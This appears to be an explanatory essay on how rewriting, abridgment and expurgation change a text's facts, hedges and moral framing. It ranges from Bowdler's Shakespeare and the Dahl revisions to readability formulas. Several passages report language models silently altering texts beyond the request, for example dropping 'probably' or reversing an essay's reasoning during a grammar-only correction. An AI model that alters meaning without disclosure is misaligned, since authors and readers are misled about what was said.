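# How automated rewriting and simplification change the content and values of texts

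## What can change when a text is rewritten?

A rewrite is any new version of an existing text, made by a person or a machine. Editors polish manuscripts, and teachers put hard passages into easier words. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people have given such jobs to language models, programs that learn from large collections of writing to predict which words come next. A rewrite should usually mean the same thing as the original, called the source text, and often it does. But it can also contain different facts or a different opinion, and someone who sees only the rewrite usually has no way to tell.

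### Kinds of rewriting

Simplification is rewriting meant to make a text easier to read while keeping its meaning. *Redefining Simplicity* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sorts research in this field by how much of the text is rewritten. Lexical simplification replaces rare words with common ones, and syntactic simplification makes the grammar simpler. Sentence simplification rephrases whole sentences, while document simplification must also keep the logic intact across paragraphs.

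The prompt for simplifying sentences instructs the model to use simpler synonyms, split long sentences and delete "unimportant information", all "without altering its meaning". Much of the difficulty of the subject lies in deciding what is unimportant, and the prompt leaves that to the model. Simplifying can also mean adding text. One of the test sets, made up of medical texts, includes elaborations and insertions because lay readers often need an explanation that a doctor would skip.

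A summary gives the main points of a text in much less space, generally in the summariser's own words. An abridgment is a shortened version of a work, traditionally made up of the author's own sentences. Expurgation removes or replaces passages that an editor judges offensive or immoral. It is also called bowdlerization, after Thomas Bowdler, who published a cleaned-up Shakespeare in 1818.

The terms "abridgment", "simplification" and "expurgation" describe the rewriter's aim more than the change itself, so one cut can fit several of them. Suppose an editor preparing a long novel for schools removes a chapter set in a brothel. This shortens the book, makes the plot easier to follow and removes a scene the editor disliked. Nobody can tell from the printed page which of these the editor intended, and the editor may not be sure either.

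### The layers of meaning

Rewriting can change a text's facts, and the amount of rewording is a poor guide to the damage. Changing 200 grams of butter in a recipe to 800 alters only one digit but ruins the cake, while changing it to 0.2 kilograms leaves the quantity the same. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, use this example to explain why they wrote a separate scoring program for each of the 52 kinds of document in their test of machine editing. The general-purpose similarity measures they also tried, including another model as judge, captured at most a quarter of the variation in the specialised scores.

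Besides facts, a text can contain qualifications and implications. Qualifications are words that limit a claim, such as "probably", "in mice" or "among those who replied". Implications are what a reader infers although the text never states it. For example, "Some of the witnesses were sober" suggests that others were not. Rewriting this as "There were sober witnesses" keeps the fact but loses most of the insinuation.

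Tone is the mood of the writing, such as angry, playful or stiff. Voice is the set of habits in wording, grammar and self-reference that mark a text as one writer's. Both can change while every claim stays the same. For example, a writer can redraft an angry letter in a calmer tone and keep every complaint.

Stance is the position a text takes on a question, whether for one side, against it or somewhere in between. Moral framing is wording that presents an act or a person as right or wrong, such as "condemned" instead of "criticised". A rewrite can change the moral framing without changing the stance. For example, if a columnist opposes a tax only as a waste of money, a rewrite that calls the tax "theft" keeps the opposition but adds a moral accusation.

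Then there is what the author was trying to do: warn, console, mock, confess. In *A Modest Proposal* Jonathan Swift recommends that the Irish poor sell their children as food. A summary that reports this as Swift's policy is accurate about the sentences and wrong about the essay. (How much weight an author's aim should carry is an old dispute in literary theory.)

### A worked example

Here is an invented passage with a hedge, a moral judgement and an ironic remark.

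> The new dam probably made the flood worse. The company knew about the crack in March and told nobody downstream, which was wicked. Its directors, with admirable restraint, gave the matter one line in the annual report.

Someone asks for a version that is easier to read:

> The new dam made the flood worse. The company knew about the crack in March. It did not tell the people who lived down the river. That was very wrong. The directors showed restraint and wrote one line about it in their yearly report.

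Much of this rewrite is good. The sentences are short, the word "downstream" no longer makes the text harder to follow, and the judgement is only slightly milder. But without "probably", the text states a suspicion as fact. The irony also now reads as praise. This version is meant for readers who take words at face value, and they will wrongly conclude that the directors behaved rather well.

Someone else asks for a more professional version:

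> The new dam may have contributed to the severity of the flood. Although the company identified the crack in March, it did not notify downstream communities, which raises serious ethical concerns. The annual report addresses the matter only briefly.

The rewrite weakens the claim by replacing "probably", which means more likely than not, with "may have", which means only that it is possible. "Identified" adds a small fact by implying that the company found the crack itself. The source says only that the company knew about it, so a contractor could have found it. The author called the silence wicked, but the rewrite mentions only "concerns", and it is unclear whether anybody has them. The rewrite also omits the directors and the joke at their expense. A fact-checker would pass nearly all of it, even though it turns the author's accusation into a memo.

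A one-sentence summary for a news feed might run:

> A company failed to warn residents about a cracked dam before a deadly flood, then buried the story in its annual report.

The rewrite adds the word "deadly". It drops the hedged claim that the dam made the flood worse, but its clause order suggests a stronger claim, that the crack caused the flood. With "buried", it asserts an intention to hide that the source text only hints at. The rewrite also omits the word "wicked", but its moral framing is, if anything, harsher, because the verbs now express the blame.

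Not all of these differences are faults. An author writing to an insurer, for example, might want the professional version. Meaning drift is a difference in meaning between the source text and the rewrite that nobody asked for, so whether a change counts as drift depends on the request.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three commercial models revise student essays about self-driving cars. One student had reasoned that since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, was told to correct only the grammar. In its version, "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but America is still not ready, at least until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The revision drops the "perhaps" and gives a reason that counts against its own conclusion. The researchers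 chose this case as an illustration, so it shows that such a change can happen but not how often.

### How a language model produces a rewrite

Why would a grammar correction touch the argument at all? A human copy-editor marks up a page, and whatever the pencil does not reach stays as it was. A language model ordinarily generates a new text from the beginning, one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could produce next, given the instruction, the source text and the tokens it has already produced, and the software selects one. *DiffusER* (2022), a paper on an alternative method, sets out the standard scheme as a product of these step-by-step probabilities. If x stands for the instruction together with the source text, and y for a rewrite of N tokens, the scheme becomes:

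P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_N | x, y₁, …, y_N₋₁)

Any word of the source text may change in a rewrite, because nothing in the formula holds it fixed. A word like "probably" survives only if the model generates it again, and if training has made a smoother phrase more likely there, the model will tend to write that phrase instead. Models are good at copying, though, and most words do survive a light edit.

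Machines can also work more like the copy-editor. *Text Generation with Text-Editing Models* (Malmi, Dong and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that predict a series of edits and apply them to the source text. Some of these can insert only phrases from a restricted list, which makes them less likely to invent content. In *Learning to Model Editing Processes*, Reid and Neubig (2022) tried to model how people refine a draft over many rounds, whereas most systems produce their output in a single pass.

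Present-day chatbots can do something similar when they have tools for searching and replacing text in a file. But in the test by Laban and colleagues, four OpenAI models damaged documents somewhat more when they had tools for reading and writing files and running code than when they had none, partly because they still tended to write out whole files. The setup was basic, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The strongest of the four, GPT 5.4, also ran code far more often than the older GPT 4.1, so regenerating whole files may be becoming less common, but chatbots still usually regenerate the full text of a paragraph pasted into a chat window.

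### Silent change

A silent change is one that nobody discloses to the reader or, often, to the author. Print has conventions for disclosure, such as the word "abridged" on a title page or three dots where a sentence is missing, and word processors can track every deletion. A chatbot usually returns the new text without marking what changed. The author can compare it with the draft line by line, but that is tedious, and the errors, which Laban and colleagues call "sparse but severe", are rare enough to make it feel pointless. In their test, the three best models had damaged an average of 3 to 6 percent of a document after two edits and about 25 percent after twenty. A program can check the kinds of documents they used, such as ledgers and recipes, against the original, but no such program exists for essays.

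Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,106 employed adults, who said they used 66 percent of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, and heavily reworked or redid 5 percent. The survey covered ten kinds of work, including data analysis, and workers may have carefully checked the outputs they left alone. Still, a worker could easily miss that a rewrite had dropped a "probably". A colleague who receives the finished memo is even less likely to notice, having never seen the draft.

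### The scale of machine rewriting

More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The company classifies a sample of a million messages a month by topic. Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) bases its finding on these data. The writing category includes editing a text that the user supplies, translation, summaries, fiction and personal messages. Its smaller share need not mean people use ChatGPT less for writing, since the number of users has grown considerably over the same period. The sample leaves out company accounts and so probably understates business use, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) notes.

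United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, an account of OpenAI's 2025 usage study, reports that two-thirds of writing requests ask ChatGPT to modify a text the user supplied. Writing made up 24 percent of messages at that time. With 2.5 billion messages a day, that comes to roughly 400 million daily requests to rework an existing text, for one company's product more than a year ago. The estimate is rough, but it is unlikely to be so far off that the practice is small.

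Heavy users send many of those messages, so surveys of individuals are a useful corrective. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* reports that 51 percent of Americans never use AI for writing, down from 60 percent a year earlier, and 17 percent do so at least weekly. Among those who wrote with AI in the 2025 poll, 48 percent had it revise particular sentences or phrases and 33 percent had it revise entire documents. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 32 percent of US workers used AI on the job to write communications, documentation or instructions, and 31 percent used it to interpret, translate or summarise information. For this last use, the figure was 46 percent among workers with a bachelor's degree and 16 percent among those who stopped at high school.

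People also read rewrites they never requested. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that about half of US adults use chatbots, but six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results. These summaries restate web pages that the reader may never open.

The same survey found that 44 percent of adults use ChatGPT and about a quarter use Google's Gemini, while most other products have far fewer users. This concentration matters as much as the volume, because a model's habits change every text in the same direction. Human editors have habits too, but these vary from one editor to another, so their effects differ across thousands of manuscripts. If a model removed a hedge in only one in a thousand of those 400 million daily requests, 400,000 texts a day would make their writers sound surer than they were.

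Some shared habits are already visible in public prose. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection program over English-language web pages. It found significant signs of AI writing or substantial editing in 10 percent of a July 2026 sample, and in over a third of the pages that dated from after ChatGPT's release. The program also flagged about 1 percent of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, which gives some idea of its false alarms. The researchers also counted words and punctuation. On pages newer than ChatGPT, em dashes had become about twice as frequent since 2023, and words typical of models, such as "delve" and "testament", had more than doubled in frequency. These counts need only the published pages, but counting softened judgements or missing hedges also requires the source text, which for most web pages has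 stayed with the author, if it still exists.

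## How did expurgators change the moral content of books?

Expurgated classics are easier to study than web pages because the source text is usually still available. Anyone can compare an expurgated *Hamlet* with a full edition and see what the editor removed. It is harder to tell whether the editor removed only coarse words or also changed what the book condemns, but the comparison helps with that too.

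### The Bowdlers' promise

*The Family Shakespeare* (1807), the most famous expurgated book in English, grew out of a father's readings at home. In the eighteenth century, a banker near Bath named Thomas Bowdler used to read Shakespeare aloud to his family, skipping or altering passages without telling them. His children found out later and admired him for it. The preface offers the edition to households where the father is a less "circumspect and judicious reader".

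The banker's daughter Henrietta did most or all of the work on that first edition, which appeared anonymously and contained 20 plays. The Golda Meir Library's catalogue note, *The Family Shakespeare*, still credits her brother, also called Thomas, but the evidence for Henrietta is fairly good. According to Whiki's *Perrin 1969*, a set of reading notes on Noel Perrin's history of expurgation, a friend of hers wrote in 1811 of "Mrs. Bowdler's Shakespeare", and the nephew who settled her estate called it "my Aunt's edition". In 1818 the younger Thomas, a doctor who had given up medicine, published a new version with 36 plays.

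On the title page Thomas promised that "nothing is added to the original text", and that he had omitted only what "cannot with propriety be read aloud in a family". Henrietta had described her method more fully in an earlier preface, quoted in Senate House Library's *The Family Shakespeare*, where she admits to shortening the occasional "uninteresting or absurd scene" and replacing some obsolete words with common ones. So the book that gave us the word "bowdlerize" was also, in part, an abridgment and a simplification. Thomas restored many of the dull scenes but cut hundreds of passages that his sister had left alone. EBSCO's *Bowdler Publishes The Family Shakespeare* puts the total loss at more than 10 percent of the text, with over a hundred alterations each in *Hamlet* and *Romeo and Juliet*.

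Henrietta mostly cut. Thomas also replaced words, so his promise holds only if swapping one word for another does not count as adding. Here are some of the substitutions in the Bowdlers' text:

| Play | Shakespeare | Bowdler |
|---|---|---|
| *Henry IV, Part 1* | "damned Glendower" | "vile Glendower" |
| *Hamlet* | "For God's love, let me hear" | "For Heaven's love, let me hear" |
| *Romeo and Juliet* | "the bawdy hand of the dial is now upon the prick of noon" | "the hand of the dial is now upon the point of noon" |
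| *Othello* | "your daughter and the Moor are now making the beast with two backs" | "Your daughter and the Moor are now together" |
| *Titus Andronicus* | "There serve your lust, shadow'd from heaven's eye, And revel in Lavinia's treasury" | "There speak, and strike, shadow'd from heaven's eye, And revel with Lavinia" |

### From words to characters

The first two changes hardly matter, because Henry still hates Glendower and Hamlet still wants to hear the news. The third removes one of Mercutio's dirty jokes, but no reader will judge anybody differently because of it.

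In the line from *Othello*, Iago is shouting up at a father's window at night, and he wants the father to picture his daughter and her Black husband as animals. Thomas's replacement, that the two are "now together", could come from a worried neighbour. Thomas also cut the preceding line about "an old black ram". The reader still learns what has happened, but sees less of Iago's malice and of the racial disgust he is trying to stir up. EBSCO says Thomas never altered plot or characterization, which seems too generous.

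In *Titus*, Aaron urges two brothers to rape Lavinia. Thomas removed "take your turns" and "serve your lust", and he changed "revel in Lavinia's treasury" to "revel with Lavinia", which makes it sound as if she is joining in. He left enough other references for a reader to work out the crime eventually. He meant to protect decency, but his edits also made Aaron seem less vile in this speech than Shakespeare had made him.

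Thomas even cut moral condemnation when it was explicit enough. The Ghost in *Hamlet* contrasts virtue, which lewdness cannot move, with lust, which will leave a heavenly bed to "prey on garbage". The play contains few, if any, harsher judgements of lust, but the family edition omits the whole contrast. Presumably Thomas did not want a father to have to say "lust" and "lewdness" in front of his daughters, whether the passage condemned them or approved of them.

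Some of the good characters became milder too. Hamlet no longer asks Ophelia, in front of the court, whether he may lie in her lap, and he loses the obscene jokes that follow. He now sits down without humiliating her, which leaves her reply, "You are merry, my lord", with almost nothing to respond to. Juliet, waiting for her wedding night, calls on "civil night" instead of "love performing night". Doll Tearsheet, the prostitute in *Henry IV, Part 2*, disappears from the play.

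Smithsonian Magazine repeats a biographical dictionary's report that Ophelia's suicide became an accidental drowning in an expurgated edition. That may be true, but the queen in Shakespeare's original already describes an accident, in which a branch breaks. The suspicion of suicide comes mainly from the gravediggers and the priest, so an editor could remove it by cutting lines, without writing new ones.

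Reports about what expurgators changed are not always accurate. Thomas Bowdler kept Lady Macbeth's line "Out, damned spot!" in his edition. Index on Censorship says the Bowdler edition changed it to "Out, crimson spot!", but that wording comes from an American edition that Thomas and Stephen Bulfinch published in 1865.

### What Thomas Bowdler left alone

Thomas had strong views about the morals of the plays as well as their language. In his preface to *Measure for Measure* he complains that Angelo, a judge who tries to extort sex from a novice nun in exchange for her brother's life, "can scarcely be said to receive any punishment". He also objects to the suggestion that such a man will make a good husband. But he did not write a punishment for Angelo. In the 1818 edition he gave up on expurgating the play and printed an acting version by John Philip Kemble instead. His own version came out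 two years later. Nahum Tate had gone further in the 1680s, when he gave *King Lear* a happy ending that theatres used for more than a century.

Thomas concluded that he could not remove the adultery theme from *Othello* without "destroying the tragedy", and that the play's warning was worth some indecency. He advised families who still found it too indecent to move it "from the parlour to the cabinet". This was an honest way to handle a play he could not fully expurgate, because he put his disagreement in a preface, where readers could see it was his, and left Shakespeare's ending as it was.

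Thomas Bowdler went further with his last project, an edition of Edward Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*. His nephew oversaw its publication in 1826, after Thomas's death. Its title announces the omission of all passages "of an irreligious or immoral tendency". The title page of his Shakespeare had referred to words and expressions, but a "tendency" includes what a passage might lead readers to believe or do, even if its wording is polite. Gibbon writes very politely, but his account of the early church is notorious for its irony, and he offers human causes for the spread of Christianity where believers saw a miracle. According to Whiki, Thomas cut mostly on religious grounds. He was removing part of a historian's argument, and a young person who read only the family edition would have had trouble learning what Gibbon thought.

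### The case for Bowdler

The poet Algernon Charles Swinburne, who was no prude, wrote in 1894 that nobody had done Shakespeare better service than Bowdler, who put the plays into the hands of "intelligent and imaginative children". Many of those children would otherwise have had no Shakespeare at all, or only a prose retelling such as the Lambs' *Tales from Shakespeare*. Theatregoers didn't get the full text either. EBSCO notes that Kemble's acting version of *Othello* dropped more than a third of the play, and quotes the scholar Marvin Rosenberg, who called Bowdler's version "the most nearly authentic Shakespeare virtuous females were then likely to hear".

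The publisher printed a respectable 15,250 sets by 1900, but nobody can say how many new readers these won, since some of the families would surely have bought another edition instead. Later in the century, working-class readers could also buy a cheap "shilling Shakespeare", as Molly Yarn points out in *The sanitized Shakespeare of Mary Lamb and Henrietta Bowdler*. The argument that expurgation widened readership is therefore strongest for girls in strict households, who had little say in what they read.

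Offering a family version is also different from wanting it to be the only one. Henrietta pointed out in her preface that other editors had left everything in. Francis Jeffrey, whose praise in the *Edinburgh Review* helped make the later edition a success, went further. First Things' *Bowdlerized Shakespeare* quotes his fair complaint about the "extreme awkwardness" of stumbling on an indecent line while reading aloud to one's family, but also his view that such lines "should now cease to be printed". If publishers had taken his advice, nobody could have checked what the Bowdlers had changed.

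Opinion turned against the edition in the twentieth century. In 1916 the writer Richard Whiteing mocked Thomas's inconsistency and argued that children should learn to face the facts of life. His argument is a serious reply to Swinburne, but it depends on an adult being willing to teach those facts, and the Bowdlers had in mind a family in which everyone was too embarrassed to discuss them.

### Announcing and hiding cuts

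Readers of *The Family Shakespeare* knew the text was incomplete, but not where the cuts were. Henrietta Bowdler left out notes because people would be reading the plays aloud, so nothing on the page marked the cuts. To find them, readers had to compare the text with an uncut edition.

More transparent methods already existed. Bell's Shakespeare, edited by Francis Gentleman in the eighteenth century, printed indecent passages in italics so that readers could skip them. A 1796 Bible named after Beilby Porteus, Bishop of London, had marks at the head of the better chapters, graded by their spiritual value, and left the rest unmarked. Neither method removes any text, so readers can ignore the editor's judgment.

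Marking improper passages also draws attention to them. One reviewer of the Lambs' *Tales* objected that telling girls in a preface which book contains such passages "only serves as a stimulus to juvenile curiosity". Yarn describes a similar objection in the poet Emily Dickinson's Shakespeare club, where the men proposed marking out anything questionable in all the copies. The women refused because they did not want those passages emphasised, and said they would read everything. In the 1890s, a professor at Queen's College, London, stopped a class just before Lady Macbeth's sleepwalking speech and had the students count lines and words until they reached "damned", cross it out and write "thou", which probably made the original word more memorable.

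For an expurgator, a cut works best when the reader does not suspect it, and some editors did not disclose their cuts. According to Whiki, the New Hudson Shakespeare of 1909 contained cuts that its editors never acknowledged. A pupil who owned only that edition had no reason to look for a complete one.

### A school edition of *Fahrenheit 451*

Ray Bradbury's *Fahrenheit 451* (1953) is about a fireman in a future America whose job is to burn books. In 1967 its publisher, Ballantine Books, released an edition for high schools. Editors removed words such as "hell", "damn" and "abortion", and altered some 75 passages without asking Bradbury. Bill Crider, who compared the printings for *Paperback Quarterly* in 1980, found no mention of the changes in the school edition.

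In two small incidents, a drunk man became a "sick man", and a character who had cleaned fluff from a navel now cleaned ears. The second change is only silly, but the first turns a vice into a misfortune, since people blame a drunk and pity an invalid. The editors also removed the word "abortion" from a speech in which the fireman, Montag, loses his temper with his wife's guests. In the original, he tells one of them to go home and think about her dead husbands, her dozen abortions and the children who hate her. Readers may find the speech cruel, and Bradbury perhaps meant them to, but removing the word shortens Montag's list of charges. The editors were probably thinking of school boards and had no quarrel with the novel's message, but their changes softened some of its judgements.

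For several years Ballantine sold both versions. From 1973 it printed only the expurgated one, so adults who bought a new paperback got the school text without knowing it. Because the novel was in copyright, no rival American publisher could supply the original. Bradbury found out around 1979, more than a decade after the first cuts. In a coda to the restored edition, he says students had written to tell him of the "exquisite irony". Ballantine reset the whole book and restored the swearing.

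The changes came to light only because readers had two differing copies, and they were undone only because Bradbury was alive and famous enough to insist. Perrin distinguishes expurgation from censorship because governments usually impose censorship, while expurgators act voluntarily. The distinction is useful, but voluntary changes concerned Bradbury too. In Fahrenheit 451, the fire captain explains that the suppression of books started with publishers trying to avoid offence, not with the government.

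### One word in *Huckleberry Finn*

NewSouth Books, a small publisher in Alabama, was almost entirely open about its changes to Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Its 2011 edition replaced the slur "n-----" with "slave" more than 200 times. The editor, the Twain scholar Alan Gribben, explained the change in an introduction and reminded readers that dozens of other editions kept Twain's wording. *Publishers Weekly* reported the plan before the book came out, and people began arguing about it immediately.

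Gribben made the change because teachers had told him that they wanted to teach the novel but felt they no longer could. For years he had substituted "slave" when reading the book aloud to classes and audiences, and had noticed their relief. The elder Bowdler had also altered books as he read them aloud, but Gribben's listeners, unlike Bowdler's, probably knew about the changes.

Huck, the white boy who narrates Twain's *Huckleberry Finn*, helps an enslaved man named Jim to escape. In one scene Huck invents a steamboat explosion, and a kind woman called Aunt Sally asks whether anybody was hurt. "No'm," Huck says in Twain's text. "Killed a n-----." She answers that this is lucky, because sometimes people do get hurt. In the NewSouth edition Huck says "Killed a slave." The exchange is still horrible, and a reader can still see that Aunt Sally does not count the dead man as a person, but the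 one-word change shifts her reason from his race to his legal status.

In other passages, "slave" is even further from what the slur means. Huck's drunken father uses the slur for a free Black professor from Ohio, whose good clothes and right to vote enrage him. "Slave" is false of this man, and the father cannot stand that he is free. Twain published the novel about twenty years after abolition, when American readers could condemn slavery without giving anything up. The contempt in the slur was still common, and much of the satire targets it. A version with "slave" throughout therefore condemns slavery about as firmly as the original, but racism less clearly.

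That is a real loss, but keeping the word can hurt Black pupils. John H. Wallace, a Black school administrator in Virginia, argued in the 1980s that the novel humiliated Black pupils in class, and he produced a version without the slur. White critics who defend the original on literary grounds have not been the only Black child in a room where classmates take turns reading it aloud. One can accept the points above about Aunt Sally and still think that a fourteen-year-old should not have to endure that for the sake of the lesson. A good teacher with the full text and time to prepare the class is probably better than the NewSouth edition. If the school would otherwise drop the book, the NewSouth edition is probably better than nothing, and its readers know what was removed.

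### Roald Dahl's new wording

The revisions to Roald Dahl's children's books fall between Ballantine's secrecy and Gribben's openness. In 2020, thirty years after Dahl's death, his publisher, Puffin, and the company that manages his work began reviewing the language with the help of outside readers, who looked for anything that might hurt or exclude a child. On the copyright page of the new editions, Puffin stated that it regularly reviews the language so that the books "can continue to be enjoyed by all today". Few children read copyright pages, and the notice did not identify which words were new. In February 2023 journalists at *The Daily Telegraph* compared old and new printings and found hundreds of changes.

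Many of the changes to Roald Dahl's books were single words. Augustus Gloop in *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* went from "enormously fat" to "enormous", and Mrs Twit from "ugly and beastly" to "beastly". Other changes went well beyond anything Thomas Bowdler allowed himself. In *The Witches*, Dahl warns that a witch might be "working as a cashier in a supermarket or typing letters for a businessman". In the new edition, she might be "working as a top scientist or running a business". Where the grandmother had told the boy that he could not go round pulling the hair of every lady he met, the new edition has her say that women wear wigs for plenty of reasons and "there is certainly nothing wrong with that", a small moral lesson that Dahl did not write.

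The clearest change in what a book condemns is in *James and the Giant Peach*. Dahl's verse mocks Aunt Sponge for being "terrifically fat" and "tremendously flabby". In the new verse, she is "a nasty old brute" who deserved to be squashed. The revisers replaced an invitation to laugh at her body with one to judge her conduct. Many parents would call the new moral better, but it is different from Dahl's and was published under his name.

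The defence has considerable merit. Seven-year-olds, some of them fat themselves, cannot be expected to read a joke about fat people as a document of its time. Dahl had also revised his own work. In the first edition of *Charlie*, published in 1964, the Oompa-Loompas who work in the factory were African pygmies, and he rewrote them in the early 1970s after critics called the portrayal racist. But he made that change himself. It shows that he could be persuaded on one point, but it is little evidence of whether he would have accepted several hundred other changes, especially the sentence about wigs.

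Within a week of the protests, Puffin announced that it would keep the revised books and also publish seventeen titles with the older text in a "Classic Collection", so that readers could choose. Dahl's readers were then in roughly the same position as Henrietta Bowdler's, with both a family version and a full one for sale. But Shakespeare was out of copyright, so any printer could supply the full text, while Dahl's readers depended on Puffin for new copies of either version. E-book owners had even less control. *The Times* reported that some found an automatic update had put the revised wording in copies they had bought before the changes.

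## What was lost when editors only tried to make texts shorter or easier?

Puffin's revisers and the Bowdlers removed things they thought might do harm. Many other editors only want to make a book shorter or easier for the people they hope to reach. A book's morals and motives often survive that kind of work, but they can also change. A storyteller who replaces a play's dialogue has to describe the characters somehow, and an editor who cuts a sentence in two can lose the word that joined the halves.

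### The Lambs add a narrator

The siblings Charles and Mary Lamb published *Tales from Shakespeare* in 1807, the same year as *The Family Shakespeare*. They turned twenty plays into short prose stories for children, with Mary writing the comedies and Charles the tragedies. They left out the sexual jokes, but they mainly worked to make complicated plots short and clear. They also tried to stay close to the original, and wrote in the preface that Shakespeare's words "are used whenever it seemed possible to bring them in".

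A play usually has no narrator, so the audience has to judge the characters by what they do and what others say about them. Shakespeare first shows Lady Macbeth reading a letter in which her husband reports that witches have promised him the crown. She worries that his nature is

> too full o' the milk of human kindness
> To catch the nearest way

The nearest way is murder, and a listener gradually realises that she regards kindness as an obstacle. Charles Lamb introduces her with a verdict:

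> She was a bad, ambitious woman

Few people would call this judgement unfair. At the end of the play Malcolm calls her a "fiend-like queen", but he is the son of the man she helped to kill, so the audience can allow for his anger. A child has no such reason to doubt a narrator. Charles also omits the sleepwalking scene, in which she tries to wash blood from her hands and which makes many audiences pity her. He reports only that the couple had terrible dreams and that she died of remorse, probably by suicide.

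In *King Lear*, an old earl named Gloucester trusts the wrong son, much as Lear trusts the wrong daughters, and his enemies put out his eyes. Charles cut this subplot, keeping only the treacherous son, whom he needed for the ending. The cut makes the story much easier to follow, but it also removes Gloucester's remark that the gods kill us "for their sport". When Lear's good daughter Cordelia dies, Shakespeare's Lear asks why a rat should have life and she none, and nobody answers him. In Charles's tale, "Heaven took this innocent lady to itself in her young years". Charles keeps the deaths and admits that innocence is not always rewarded, but he adds a religious consolation after cutting the line that most directly contradicts it.

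Charles Lamb could have reported in prose what Lady Macbeth did and left the adjectives out. The Lambs hoped their stories would strengthen children's virtue, so some of the moralising was deliberate, and the change from drama to prose gave them room for it.

### Condensed books

Commercial condensers usually kept the author's sentences and took pieces out of them. The American publisher Reader's Digest began its Condensed Books in 1950, with several shortened books in each volume. Barbara Morgan, the series' editor-in-chief, explains in Deseret News' *Reader's Digest Condensed Books Fully 40 Years Old* that her staff cut 30 to 50 percent of a book, taking words out of sentences and lines out of paragraphs so that the cuts were "barely perceptible".

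Morgan meant this as a mark of good craftsmanship, and it is one. But as with *The Family Shakespeare*, buyers knew that the text was incomplete and not where the cuts were. The words that come out of a sentence most easily are modifiers and asides, such as "almost", "probably" or "or so she thought". A condenser who works in this way can easily lose a writer's hedges. (This is an inference from the procedure, not a count of actual cuts.)

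Some authors shortened their own books. During the Second World War, American troops received cheap paperbacks called Armed Services Editions, and the publishers labelled the shortened ones "condensed for wartime reading". The University of Virginia Library notes that Jean Stafford and Francis Hackett cut theirs for the series. Authors can also lose something good by cutting, but they at least know what each removed sentence was for.

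In 2007 the critic Adam Gopnik reviewed a British line of condensed classics for *The New Yorker*. He thought the editors had done an excellent job, but concluded that what makes writing matter is "a voice, however odd or ordinary", and that masterpieces depend on their excesses. An editor replied on the blog of Select Editions (2007), as the Reader's Digest series was later called, that a modern publisher might have asked Herman Melville to cut huge pieces from *Moby-Dick*. That is quite possible, but Melville could have argued, refused, or written something better to fill the gap.

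Editors also influence a series through the books they choose. Another post on the same blog praises old Hollywood films for their "clear value structure", in which the good guys always win, and its writer admits to recommending books on similar grounds. Subscribers could therefore get a more morally clear-cut selection of novels than a bookshop would offer, even if nobody changed the judgements in them.

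The benefit of condensing books was that they could reach more readers. Deseret News' *Condensed Books from Reader's Digest Issuing 200th Volume* reports worldwide sales of 750 million copies across 914 titles. John Zinsser, who worked on the series from 1951 to 1987, produced nearly 800 condensations, including works by William Faulkner, John Steinbeck and John le Carré. According to his son, quoted in The Bulletin's *Zinsser condensed books for Reader’s Digest series* (2008), he believed ardently in bringing good stories to people who might not otherwise read. Sales figures cannot show how many subscribers were such people, but some probably were.

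Publishers of abridged children's classics make a similar case. One series, quoted in The Horn Book's *Abridge too far?*, promises a gentle introduction without "the frustrations of difficult vocabulary and complex themes". The publisher counts the absence of complex themes as a benefit, but a missing theme is harder for a child to notice than a difficult word, which the child can look up later.

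### How a readability formula works

An editor who condenses a text relies on taste. Schoolbook publishers also wanted a numerical measure of difficulty, partly because some American states would consider only reading books that scored at the right level. Readability formulas provide this measure by estimating how hard a text is from features that a clerk or a computer can count.

*Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas* (Anderson and Davison, 1986) describes an early readability formula from 1928. Vogel and Washburne collected 700 books that 37,000 children had said they liked, and measured features such as the number of rare words. They looked for the combination of features that best predicted the reading scores of the children who had liked each book. The predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match.

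The best-known modern formula is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which researchers developed for the US Navy in the 1970s. The result corresponds to a year of American schooling:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The invented sentence "Anna left the school because the headmaster lied to her parents" has 11 words and 16 syllables, so its grade is 4.29 + 17.16 − 15.59 = 5.86, near the end of fifth grade. An editor can lower the grade by replacing "because" with a full stop. The average sentence is then five words long, and the grade falls to 1.95 + 16.52 − 15.59 = 2.88.

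| Version | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna left the school because the headmaster lied to her parents. | 11 | 1 | 16 | 5.86 |
| Anna left the school. The headmaster lied to her parents. | 10 | 2 | 14 | 2.88 |
| The headmaster lied to Anna's parents. So she left the school. | 11 | 2 | 15 | 2.65 |

The split lowers the supposed difficulty by three grades, but it also removes the reason Anna left. In the first version, the headmaster's lie makes her leave. In the second, she may have left for any reason, and he may have lied afterwards to cover it up. The reader still knows that he lied, but not whether he is to blame for her leaving.

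The third version keeps the reason and has the lowest grade, because "so" is a short word. An editor can therefore lower the grade without deleting the reason. But the formula does not reward keeping it, and an editor in a hurry will find it quicker to add a full stop than to write a new sentence.

Formulas also measure the difficulty of words poorly. *Readability Formulas* (UXmatters, 2019) recounts a team's revision of an apartment lease for tenants who read poorly. The team changed the heading "Security Deposit" to "Promise Money", which has fewer syllables and more common words. The new heading scored better on every formula, but it was the only change that failed when the team tested the lease with real readers. Adults who struggle to read may still know what a security deposit is, particularly if they have paid one.

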